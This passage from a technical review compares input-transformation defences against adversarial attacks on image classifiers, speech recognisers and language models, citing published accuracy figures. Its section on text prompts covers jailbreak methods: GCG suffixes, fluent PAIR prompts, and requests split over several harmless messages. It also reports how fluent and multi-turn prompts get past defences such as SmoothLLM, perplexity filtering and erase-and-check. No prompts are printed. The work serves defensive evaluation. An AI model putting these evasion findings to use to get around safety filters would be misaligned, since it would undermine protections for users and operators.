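| ImageNet, 2×2 median | 68.1 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 57.0 |
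| ImageNet, non-local means | 57.1 | 68.7 | 65.4 | 64.5 |

δ is 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet. The noise greatly improves colour rounding, but on ImageNet the noise alone does as well as the two combined. Adding noise to the median filter barely helps on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it lowers accuracy on both attacked and clean images. This fits the recovery window, since adding noise to a filter that is already strong enough may push the image past that window.

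Sharad and colleagues also attacked the method with BPDA and EOT, using colour rounding as the filter and 100 ImageNet images. Without noise, the model's average confidence in the attacker's target class reached 80% in fewer than 20 steps. With noise, it took about 45 steps to reach 60% at δ = 0.1 and 140 at δ = 0.2. The attacker also needed larger perturbations when noise was added, but the defence still failed.

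### Identifying the attack before choosing

Xu and colleagues' results also show how much accuracy an operator could gain by always identifying the attack correctly. On MNIST, the model classified 62.7% of attacked images correctly with the best single filter, averaged over all attacks, and using the best filter for each attack would raise this to 81.5%. The gain would be much smaller on the two sets of photographs, where the best single filter was the 2-by-2 median filter. Accuracy would rise from 68.1% to 72.0% on ImageNet and from 77.3% to 77.7% on CIFAR-10.

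These averages weight all attacks equally. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) treats the worst result for each input, the stricter measure described earlier, as the better guide to security. That measure also covers attackers who choose the type of perturbation the system identifies least reliably.

Some methods can identify known attacks quite accurately. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson (2023) trained a network to sort perturbations into 17 classes, covering five attacks, four of them at four budgets each. Its accuracy was 99.4% when given the exact perturbation, which an operator can't compute without the clean original. Accuracy fell to 85.05% when it was given a fingerprint extracted from the attacked image using JPEG.

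Neither figure covers unfamiliar attacks, which Nicholson discusses only as a possible extension. A classifier with 17 fixed classes must assign a new attack to one of them, even if it fits poorly. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) instead trains a denoiser to recover the perturbation, and reports that this works well on attack types absent from training. An operator could then choose a filter by the perturbation's shape without identifying the attack.

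Misidentifying an attack lowers accuracy more when the defences are more specialised. On MNIST, sending an image from the L0 attack to 1-bit colour instead of the 3-by-3 median lowers the chance of a correct answer from 67% to zero. If the operator identified that attack 85% of the time, accuracy on it would be 57%, ten points below always using the median.

Choosing the wrong defence lowers accuracy less when the options are similar. In the Shield experiments, JPEG at quality 90 suited Carlini-Wagner and quality 20 suited FGSM, and swapping them lowered accuracy by 7 and 11 points respectively. Always using quality 40 would give 71.0% accuracy on Carlini-Wagner and 51.8% on FGSM. To do better on both attacks, an operator choosing between 90 and 20 would have to identify the attack correctly at least 63% of the time.

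*FlowPure* (2025) takes specialisation further by training purifiers for particular attacks. It reports that when the attacker was unaware of the purifier, the deterministic versions protected well against PGD and Carlini-Wagner with no loss of clean accuracy. Under fully adaptive attacks, every purifier in the study collapsed, the deterministic ones most severely. A version trained on Gaussian noise rather than on a particular attack did best against these adaptive attacks.

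#### Routing each input

The closest recent systems send inputs to different models instead of different purifiers. *Divided We Fall* (2025) combines networks trained on clean images with networks trained on attacked ones, and tests the combination with attacks optimised through the whole system. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) applies a similar idea to graphs, which are sets of linked data points. When its component models' predictions for a data point differ strongly, the router gives less weight to the majority and more to the minority, since the minority may be the robust models.

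A router also gives the attacker another target. Such systems usually compute F(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) fᵢ(x), where fᵢ is a component model and aᵢ is its weight from the router. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes attacks that aim to change only the weights aᵢ(x). An attacker could similarly target a router that chooses filters, making an L0 perturbation look faint and widespread so that the router sends it to colour rounding. Even without such an attack, adjusting the defence to each image may not help. Lin and colleagues found that estimating the noise level from the image added no robustness on shopping pages.

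*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes a method that does not need to identify the attack. Once a detector has flagged an image, the method attacks it again, lowering the model's confidence in its current label until the label changes, and returns the new label. This label is likely to be correct if the original attack stopped just past the decision boundary. Morimoto and colleagues report more consistent results across attacks than with input transformations, on images and speech. They expect the method to work less well on images far from the boundary and on targeted attacks towards classes to which the model had assigned low probability.

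False alarms lower this method's accuracy on clean images. The method keeps going until the label changes, so every clean image that the model classified correctly but the detector flagged ends up with a wrong label. If the detector flags 5% of clean images, clean accuracy would fall by about five points.

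## Text prompts and speech

Choosing a filter to counter an attack on images depends on measuring how many pixels the attack changes and by how much. A sound recording is also a list of numbers, so changes to it can be measured the same way, and many of the same filters apply. Text has no comparable measure, because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list, and replacing one token with another is never a slight change.

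The text attacks in this section are jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) points out that people don't check these prompts, so the attacker gains little by keeping a change small. The paper therefore limits the attacker's computation, to 513,000 model evaluations, rather than the size of the change.

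How the prompt works matters most to a defender. Some attackers take a plain request and append a machine-optimised string, which usually looks like gibberish. Others write fluent prompts that present the request as, for example, part of a story.

### Character changes and a vote

An optimiser chooses the tokens of an adversarial string for their combined effect on one model. Changing a single character can split the text into different tokens and remove that effect. A fluent adversarial prompt works through its meaning, which remains clear despite a few typing errors.

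Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing 10% of the characters in a suffix from GCG, a widely used optimiser, could cut the suffix's success rate below 1%. Their defence, which is based on randomized smoothing, makes N copies of the prompt, changes a share q of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge program labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the defence returns an answer from the majority, or a harmless one if the vote is tied.

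The benefit of voting follows from their formula. Their prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including a 95-character suffix. At q = 10%, each copy has 16 changed characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If the suffix stops working once eight of its characters have changed, a single copy blocks the attack about 78% of the time, and a vote over ten copies blocks it about 99% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the attack still works after more changes than the defence makes.

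In the experiments, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. The defence reduced both rates to below 1%. Against PAIR, which uses a second language model to write fluent prompts, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. These models date from 2023 or earlier.

Ten copies require ten runs of the model, and the changed characters make ordinary questions harder to read. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoids this loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote comes out harmless. But as they describe it, the variant would also answer the original attacked prompt whenever the copies defeated the attack, so its reported robustness is hard to explain.

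### Rewriting and filtering prompts

Paraphrasing uses another language model to rewrite the prompt, aiming to keep the request but remove the adversarial string. Retokenisation keeps every character but splits the text into smaller tokens, for example "studying" into "study" and "ing". Jain and colleagues tested both against GCG suffixes. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered, and the last column is for requests with no suffix and no defence.

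| Model | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, paraphrased | Suffix, retokenised | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79 | 5 | 52 | 5 |
| Guanaco | 96 | 33 | 52 | 31 |
| Alpaca | 96 | 88 | – | 95 |
| Falcon | 70 | – | 78 | 78 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the adversarial suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which answers most harmful requests even without the suffix. How often a model refuses harmful requests when not under attack limits what this kind of defence can achieve, much as a classifier's accuracy on clean images limits what an image filter can achieve.

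Retokenisation worked less well than paraphrasing. It also raised the share of plain harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%, perhaps because Vicuna's training had taught it to refuse such requests only when they were tokenised normally. Both methods made answers to ordinary requests worse. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday instructions, retokenisation lowered Vicuna's win rate from 54.4% to 47.6%. Paraphrasing lowered scores by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco.

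A perplexity filter blocks gibberish instead of repairing it. It uses a language model's probability p for each of the n tokens, given the tokens before it, to compute

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

which is high when the text is hard to predict. The filter caught at least 99% of the GCG prompts on all five models that Jain and colleagues tested. It also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, or 9% when it checked ten tokens at a time. They consider that too many to reject outright and suggest paraphrasing the flagged prompts, which would spare most users the loss of quality.

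In adaptive tests, attackers with full access could get past paraphrasing but struggled against perplexity filtering, though this may change as text optimisers improve.

### Erasing tokens with a guarantee

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) offers a guarantee against adversarial strings added to a prompt. Its method, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on the original and every shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them as harmful.

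If the attacker appends up to 20 tokens and the defence deletes up to 20, one of the shortened versions must be the attacker's original request. The defence therefore catches attacked requests at least as often as the filter catches plain ones, whatever the suffix contains and even if the attacker knows the defence. PatchCleanser applies the same idea with masks, but it needs a second round of them because any wrong label counts as an error. Here the only error that matters is passing a harmful prompt as safe, so the defence can reject a prompt if the filter flags any version of it.

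With Llama 2 as the filter, the guaranteed detection rate was 92% on a standard set of harmful requests. A small classifier trained for the task caught all 120 of its test requests. The defence wrongly blocked about 3% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with the classifier.

The computation needed rises steeply if the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. A 30-token prompt has about 768,000 versions with up to six tokens missing, and checking them all took 28 seconds per prompt even with the small classifier. The guarantee also requires a recognisable request to remain after the deletions, and a fluent prompt may not contain one.

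### Fluent prompts in 2026

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested these defences on six recent open-weight models, using 100 mostly fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources, none of them designed to get past any of the defences. Four of the models refused every prompt even without a defence, so the table shows the percentage of prompts that succeeded on each of the other two, and the average over all six.

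| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 56 | 13.3 |
| SmoothLLM | 38 | 49 | 15.2 |
| rewriting and voting | 32 | 62.5 | 16.0 |
| masking, refilling and voting | 36 | 28 | 10.7 |
| erase-and-check | 20 | 43 | 13.2 |
| perplexity filter | 11 | 52 | 11.5 |

No defence lowered the average by more than three points. The perplexity score never crossed the threshold in 3,000 checks, because the prompts read like normal text. A separate check on token ratios filtered some prompts, which may explain the drop on Phi-4. Rewriting is designed to preserve meaning, so it also preserves a harmful request. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) likewise notes that paraphrasing leaves requests in ordinary language largely intact.

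Pratap and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that defences can make a model less safe. They cite the rise in attack success rate from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM. But the rate also rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-r1 under erase-and-check, which, as Kumar and colleagues designed it, can only block prompts and so can't turn a refusal into an answer. That rise probably reflects differences between runs or in how the tests scored answers, and the change on Phi-4 could have the same cause. So could Granite's improvement from 56% to 28% under masking, the largest in the table.

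The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the choice of defence, at least for single prompts. When attackers spread a request over four messages, each harmless by itself, they jailbroke all six models at least some of the time and succeeded in 42% of conversations. A monitor that read the whole conversation flagged only 12% of the successful attacks.

It is less clear how much these defences worsen current models' answers to ordinary requests. Pratap and colleagues didn't test such requests, and *AlcaTRAz* (2026) notes that most studies of prompt perturbation don't measure this effect either.

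### Filtering speech

Attacks on speech are closer to attacks on images. An attacker adds a faint sound to a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribes it as something else. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about" was transcribed as "browse to evil dot com". Like feature squeezing, WaveGuard detects attacks by comparing the outputs for the original and transformed inputs. It transcribes each recording before and after a transformation and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ by too many characters.

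Three of the transformations have close equivalents for images. Quantisation rounds each sample to one of 64 levels, resampling reduces 16,000 samples per second to 6,000 and interpolates the missing ones, and filtering weakens the highest and lowest frequencies. Two others rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. Mel inversion keeps only the strength of frequency bands spaced to roughly match human hearing, and linear predictive coding keeps the settings of a simple model of the vocal tract.

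The table gives detection accuracy in per cent, where 50% is no better than guessing. Audio samples range from −32,768 to 32,767, and the adaptive attacker could change each by up to 500. The last column gives the largest change this attacker made to any sample in a recording, averaged over recordings. Without a defence, this average was 81.

| Transformation | Unaware, chosen phrase | Unaware, any error | Adaptive, chosen phrase | Adaptive attacker's largest change |
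|---|---|---|---|---|
| quantisation | 98.5 | 88 | 50 | 215 |
| resampling | 100 | 88 | 50 | 342 |
| filtering | 99.5 | 86 | 50 | 92 |
| Mel inversion | 100 | 92 | 95.5 | 500 |
| linear predictive coding | 100 | 83 | 86 | 500 |

The choice of transformation hardly matters if the attacker is unaware of the defence. The three simple transformations fail completely against an adaptive attacker, who could also get past filtering with a perturbation only 14% larger than the one needed against the undefended system. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong, 2025) suggests a low-pass filter as a potential defence for the recogniser Whisper, but the WaveGuard result gives little reason to expect the filter to stop an attacker who knows about it.

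Mel inversion and linear predictive coding failed only when the average change exceeded 2,000, which is clearly audible. The figures for both transformations are upper bounds. Hussain and colleagues argue that attacking through a transformation is harder in speech than in images, because the attacker must get a whole phrase right instead of one label. This argument applies only to attackers who want a particular phrase.

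In speech, too, the best defence depends partly on the norm used to limit the attack. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, tested 22 transformations on systems that identify a speaker by voice. Two transformations of the raw waveform worked best against L-infinity attacks, while transformations of the extracted voice features often worked best against white-box L2 attacks. Most of the 22 became ineffective once the attacker adapted, but combining a feature-level transformation with adversarial training raised accuracy by 13.62% over adversarial training alone in a full white-box test.

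#### Compression and purification

*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) compares two ordinary compression formats, MP3 and Opus, with neural codecs, which compress sound using trained networks. The attacker used PGD without knowing about the compression and could change each sample by up to 0.001 of the recording's peak. The table gives word error rates, the number of wrong, missing or added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

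| Recording and defence | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| clean, none | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| attacked, none | 38.5 | 10.1 |
| attacked, MP3 | 19.6 | 17.5 |
| attacked, Opus | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| attacked, EnCodec (neural) | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| attacked, Mimi (neural) | 8.9 | 5.2 |

Random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation left Whisper's error rate at 5.2%, so the perturbation's structure caused the damage, as it does with images. MP3 and Opus compression halved Whisper's error rate but raised wav2vec 2.0's, probably because the compression did more damage than the attack. So an operator can't choose a compression format based on the attack alone.

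A neural codec encodes sound in successive stages, each correcting the error left by the previous one. Prescott and colleagues found a recovery window here too, between using too few stages, which damaged the speech, and too many, which preserved the perturbation.

Prescott and colleagues' first adaptive test, which used BPDA and EOT, made the codecs look more robust than they were at low and medium numbers of stages. Whisper's error rate was only about 7% with EnCodec or Mimi, even though the attacker had five times the budget of the unaware one, which is a common sign of a weak attack. When they replaced BPDA's crude gradient with a smooth approximation of the codec's rounding, error rates rose substantially at low and medium numbers of stages, and the medium settings lost most of their advantage.

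*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to purify spoken commands and reports robust accuracy up to 20 points higher than adversarial training. Its adaptive attack computed gradients with the adjoint method, which Lee and Kim later found unreliable for image purifiers, so a better attack might reduce that advantage.

Purification can also change the voice itself. *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* (2024) tested it on a system that copies a speaker's voice. Purification cut attack success rates of 99.5% and 100% to 0.4% and 2.3%, but as the number of diffusion steps grew, unattacked recordings quickly sounded less like the original speaker.

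## How to compare candidates and decide

MP3 compression halved one speech recogniser's error rate under attack and raised another's. An operator can therefore use published results to choose which transformations to try, but has to compare those transformations on the system being protected.

### Describing the attacker

The operator should first write down what the attacker can see (weights, scores, labels or nothing), what they can change (a whole image, one region, one photo on a page), how often they can try, and whether they could guess the defence. The answers narrow the list of candidates. Weak noise is worth testing only against attackers who have to search by querying, and masks need a limit on patch size. If a service runs on a model with public weights, the attacker can compute gradients even when the service returns only labels.

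Some real attackers don't compute perturbations at all. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, including by people wearing masks or using deepfakes. A filter that removes faint perturbations wouldn't help with either problem.

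### Tuning the candidates

The operator should set a limit on the loss of clean accuracy before looking at any results under attack. Otherwise, they may be tempted to accept whatever loss the best-scoring filter causes. The operator then gives each candidate the strongest setting that stays within the limit.

For their shopping agent, Lin and colleagues tried JPEG qualities from 10 to 95, colour depths from 2 to 7 bits and noise from 1/255 to 32/255. For each transformation, they kept the setting that lowered performance on clean inputs the most without lowering it more than the purifier did. They also checked that their versions of published purifiers reproduced the published accuracies within the margin of error, which guards against beating a purifier only because it was badly implemented.

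A defence's measured performance loss on clean inputs is only an estimate. The four-step Divide-and-Conquer purifier lost 3.0 points on 200 clean pages, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 6.5, and 1.0 point on 200 new pages. Two defences with equal measured losses may therefore differ by several points in their true losses. The operator should choose settings on one set of inputs and report results on another, because part of the winner's lead on the first set is probably luck.

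Some filters can't be tuned finely. The smallest median window, 2 by 2, lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.6 points, so an operator who can accept a loss of at most two points can't use a median filter on that dataset.

### Running the attacks

The test should include at least one attack from each family the attacker might use, plus one optimised through each candidate defence. The operator should also run the optimised attacks for longer and check that accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows.

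The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library for machine-learning security, makes a first attempt easy. Its *art.defences.preprocessor* module implements bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise, among other defences. By default, the library's attacks estimate gradients through these defences with the simplest form of BPDA, which suits bit-depth reduction but not diffusion purifiers.

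The default settings also need care, because an operator who accepts them could end up testing a defence that does nothing. Bit-depth reduction keeps 8 bits by default, which leaves an ordinary image file unchanged. Gaussian noise has a default standard deviation of 1.0, which is the whole range from black to white on a 0-to-1 scale. Unless the operator changes the settings, the module adds this noise only during training. The documentation gives no guidance on which defence to use for which attack. Its entries for bit-depth reduction and JPEG contain a warning about the defences' limitations and a link to the evaluation advice by Carlini and colleagues.

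The number of test images determines how small a difference the operator can detect. Telling 84% from 87% takes roughly 1,100 images per filter, if the two sets of results are independent. Testing every filter on the same images usually reduces that number, because some images are hard for all of them. Some attacks are too slow for samples this large. The L0 version of Carlini-Wagner took Xu and colleagues 367 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so 1,100 images would have taken over four days. A reasonable compromise is to run fast attacks on many images and slow ones on a subset, reporting an interval for each result.

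For each candidate, the operator should report the share of inputs that survive every attack, as *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends, and the time per decision. Time per run understates the time per decision when a defence votes over several runs. On a shopping page, the purifier SSNI took 12.35 seconds per run and voted over ten runs, or about two minutes per decision. Four-step DC was more robust and took 1.05 seconds per run over four runs, or about four seconds per decision.

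### Comparing with adversarial training

A filter should also outperform the alternative of changing the model. NIST names three classes of defence that have proven resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing, and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically but doesn't yet scale well. NIST doesn't list simple input filters, and it mentions a diffusion denoiser only as a way to improve randomized smoothing. It asks for tests against strong adaptive attacks and warns that all three classes trade accuracy for robustness.

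RobustBench, a public leaderboard, gives a baseline for adversarial training. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 entries as of April 2026, with accuracies in per cent. The attacker knows the network and has an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| adversarial training, 2024, medium-sized network | 92.16 | 67.73 |
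| adversarial training, 2024, top entry | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| MixedNUTS, an ordinary and a robust network combined | 95.19 | 69.71 |

The loss of clean accuracy in the best adversarially trained network has fallen from nearly eight points to about one. That is less than the 1.7 points lost with 4-bit colour in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, although the networks differ. MixedNUTS even has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network. The drawback is heavy computation, as the top entry is a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images.

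The baseline is weaker on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the top RobustBench entry has 75.22% accuracy on clean inputs and 42.66% under attack. An operator who rents a model through an online service can't retrain it, and there may be no adversarially trained version to switch to. Preprocessing is then one of the few options left, but the lack of alternatives doesn't make it more robust.

RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks built for a particular network, which can reverse an apparent gain. MeanSparse, for example, adds a step inside an adversarially trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal values. On the top CIFAR-10 network, this step seemed to raise accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack using BPDA lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy. The same reversal occurred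 on another CIFAR-10 network and on CIFAR-100. An operator who adds a filter to a robust network should expect similar reversals.

Xu and colleagues found a large gain from combining adversarial training with 1-bit colour reduction on MNIST. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, an adversarially trained network classified 14.84% of images correctly, an ordinary network with 1-bit colour classified 87.60% correctly, and the combination classified 94.21% correctly. But the adversarially trained network had trained only on changes of up to 0.3, the attack didn't account for the colour reduction, and 1-bit colour suits black and white digits far better than photographs.

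### Choosing between two filters on CIFAR-10

When two filters have different clean costs, the choice depends on how often attacks occur. If a share p of inputs carries an attack, C is a filter's clean accuracy and R its accuracy under that attack, then

overall accuracy = (1 − p) · C + p · R

Suppose the second filter gives up ΔC points of clean accuracy compared with the first and gains ΔR points under attack. It is better overall when

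p > ΔC / (ΔC + ΔR)

If ΔR is zero or negative, it is never better.

Xu and colleagues report clean accuracy of 93.11% with 4-bit colour and 89.29% with the 2-by-2 median filter, so ΔC is 3.82. For the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, ΔR is 88 − 7 = 81, so the break-even share is 3.82 / (3.82 + 81), or 4.5%. The table gives the break-even share for several attacks, all made without knowledge of the filter.

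| Attack | 4-bit colour | 2×2 median | Median better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L0, next class | 7 | 88 | 4.5% |
| BIM | 29 | 56 | 12% |
| FGSM | 21 | 38 | 18% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity, next class | 69 | 84 | 20% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, next class | 84 | 87 | 56% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, least likely class | 84 | 83 | never |

The operator can also use no filter, which keeps clean accuracy at 94.84%. Against the L0 attack, the unfiltered network beats both filters until attacks reach 5.9% of inputs, and the median filter is best above that. So 4-bit colour is never the best choice against this attack, even below its break-even share of 4.5%. Against the L-infinity attack, 4-bit colour is the best of the three options when between 2.4% and 20% of inputs are attacked. If non-local means is also an option, it does best between 15% and 32%.

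Both thresholds are uncertain, especially the one for L-infinity. If the results for the two filters were independent samples of 100 images, the 95% interval for the L-infinity threshold would run from about 13% to 53%. The L0 interval would be only 4.1% to 5.0%, because the gap between the filters under attack is so large. The thresholds also combine accuracy on attacked images that the network had originally classified correctly with clean accuracy on the whole test set. Correcting for this mismatch raises them only slightly, to 4.7% for L0 and 21% for L-infinity.

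The formula weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake on an attacked input does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, ΔR becomes k · ΔR. With k = 10, the L-infinity threshold falls from 20% to 2.5%. For a system that unlocks doors or approves payments, k could be much larger than 10.

#### An uncertain mix of attacks

An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming can compare filters by their average accuracy, weighting each attack by how likely it seems. With equal weights for all eleven attacks, 4-bit colour averages 44.82% and the median filter 77.27%, which puts the threshold at 10.5%. But four of the eleven are sparse attacks, which favour the median filter, and nothing suggests that real attackers use them that often.

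A rough estimate of the mix of attacks may be enough to choose a defence. Suppose 10% of inputs carry an attack, and every attack is either sparse or one of the three L2 attacks. The median filter is then better than 4-bit colour if at least 47% of the attacks are sparse. An operator who expects mostly L2 attacks can choose 4-bit colour without estimating the mix more precisely.

The share of attacked inputs is often harder to estimate than the mix of attacks. In NIST's phishing example it was 2.2%, but only among samples for which the detector's result was uncertain. If 2.2% of CIFAR-10 images carried an attack from the equal mix, the unfiltered network would beat both filters when all mistakes were equally harmful. 4-bit colour would become worthwhile once a mistake on an attacked image was about twice as harmful as one on an unattacked image, and the median filter once it was more than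 five times as harmful.

#### The worst case

An attacker limited to ready-made attacks would choose the L0 attack against 4-bit colour, where accuracy falls to 7%, and against non-local means, where it falls to 11%. Against the median filter, the attacker would choose FGSM, which leaves 38% accuracy.

Worst-case reasoning therefore favours the median filter, but it ignores clean accuracy unless the operator has limited how much can be lost. With the worst-case figures in the formula, the median filter beats 4-bit colour above 11% and the unfiltered network above 13%. The 38% is also optimistic, because it covers one attack and doesn't take the worst result for each image.

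#### An attacker who optimises through the filter

None of these figures applies to an adaptive attacker. If such an attacker reduces the accuracy of both filters to zero, ΔR disappears and the operator does best to use no filter. The median filter may keep some accuracy. Eleftheriadis and colleagues tested it on a different network, using PGD computed through the filter with a budget close to 8/255, and it kept 26% accuracy. Even if that figure held here, the median filter would beat the unfiltered network only when more than about 18% of inputs were attacks. The top adversarially trained network on RobustBench would beat an ordinary one once attacks exceeded 1.5% of inputs.

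An adaptive attacker can also change which setting of a defence is best. Lin and colleagues tested a version of four-step DC with more noise, which lowered clean accuracy by a further 2.3 points. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, the extra noise raised accuracy only from 87.5% to 89.2%, so it would improve overall accuracy only if attacks made up more than 58% of inputs. Against an attacker who knew the defence, it raised accuracy from 57.5% to 80.8%, which lowers that threshold to 9%. Both thresholds are rough because they are based on 60 attacked pages, but an operator who tested only the unaware attacker would probably have chosen the weaker setting, with less noise.

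### Candidates for each attack family

The table lists a starting candidate for each attack family. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the evidence comes from tests against attackers who didn't know the defence.

| Attack family | Plausible transformation | Supporting evidence | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels changed a lot | Median filter | Xu and colleagues: accuracy rose from 0% to 88% on CIFAR-10 | Altered pixels grouped together; optimising through the filter |
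| Faint changes that stop just past the decision boundary | Any mild filter or noise; choose the lowest clean cost | Dziedzic and Krishnan: five transformations each restored about 85% on CIFAR-10 | A larger perturbation; BPDA or EOT |
| Faint changes that use the full budget | Stronger rounding, such as dithering to three levels | Belousov and colleagues: accuracy rose from 0% to 87.8% under PGD at 3/255 | A larger budget; probably also optimising through the dithering |
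| One visible patch | Overlapping masks with a vote | Xiang and colleagues: proof for 62.1% of ImageNet images with a 2% patch, whatever the attacker knows | Larger or additional patches; objects that a mask can hide |
| Query attacks | Weak fresh noise | Byun and colleagues: mean attack success fell from 87.9% to 10.0% on ImageNet | Larger steps, repeated queries, substitute models |
| Perturbations transferred from another model | A purifier trained on many surrogate models | *MAPE*: accuracy rose from 0.4% to 69.9% on Mini-ImageNet | Access to the defended system, which cut accuracy to 2.3% |
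| Visible perturbations built to survive web processing | Diffusion purification at full image size | Lin and colleagues: 85.0% accuracy, against 40.0% for the best simple filter at equal clean cost | Optimising through the purifier, which cut accuracy to 57.5% |
| Any perturbation within a small L2 radius | Randomized smoothing | Cohen and colleagues: proof for 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, whatever the attacker knows | Longer perturbations, including most L-infinity budgets on large images |
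| Machine-optimised text added to a prompt | Perplexity filter or paraphrasing | Jain and colleagues: the perplexity filter caught at least 99% of such prompts | Fluent prompts |
| Faint sounds added to speech | Rebuilding the sound with Mel inversion and comparing transcripts | Hussain and colleagues: 95.5% detection accuracy against an adaptive attacker who wanted a chosen phrase | Larger changes, which people can hear |
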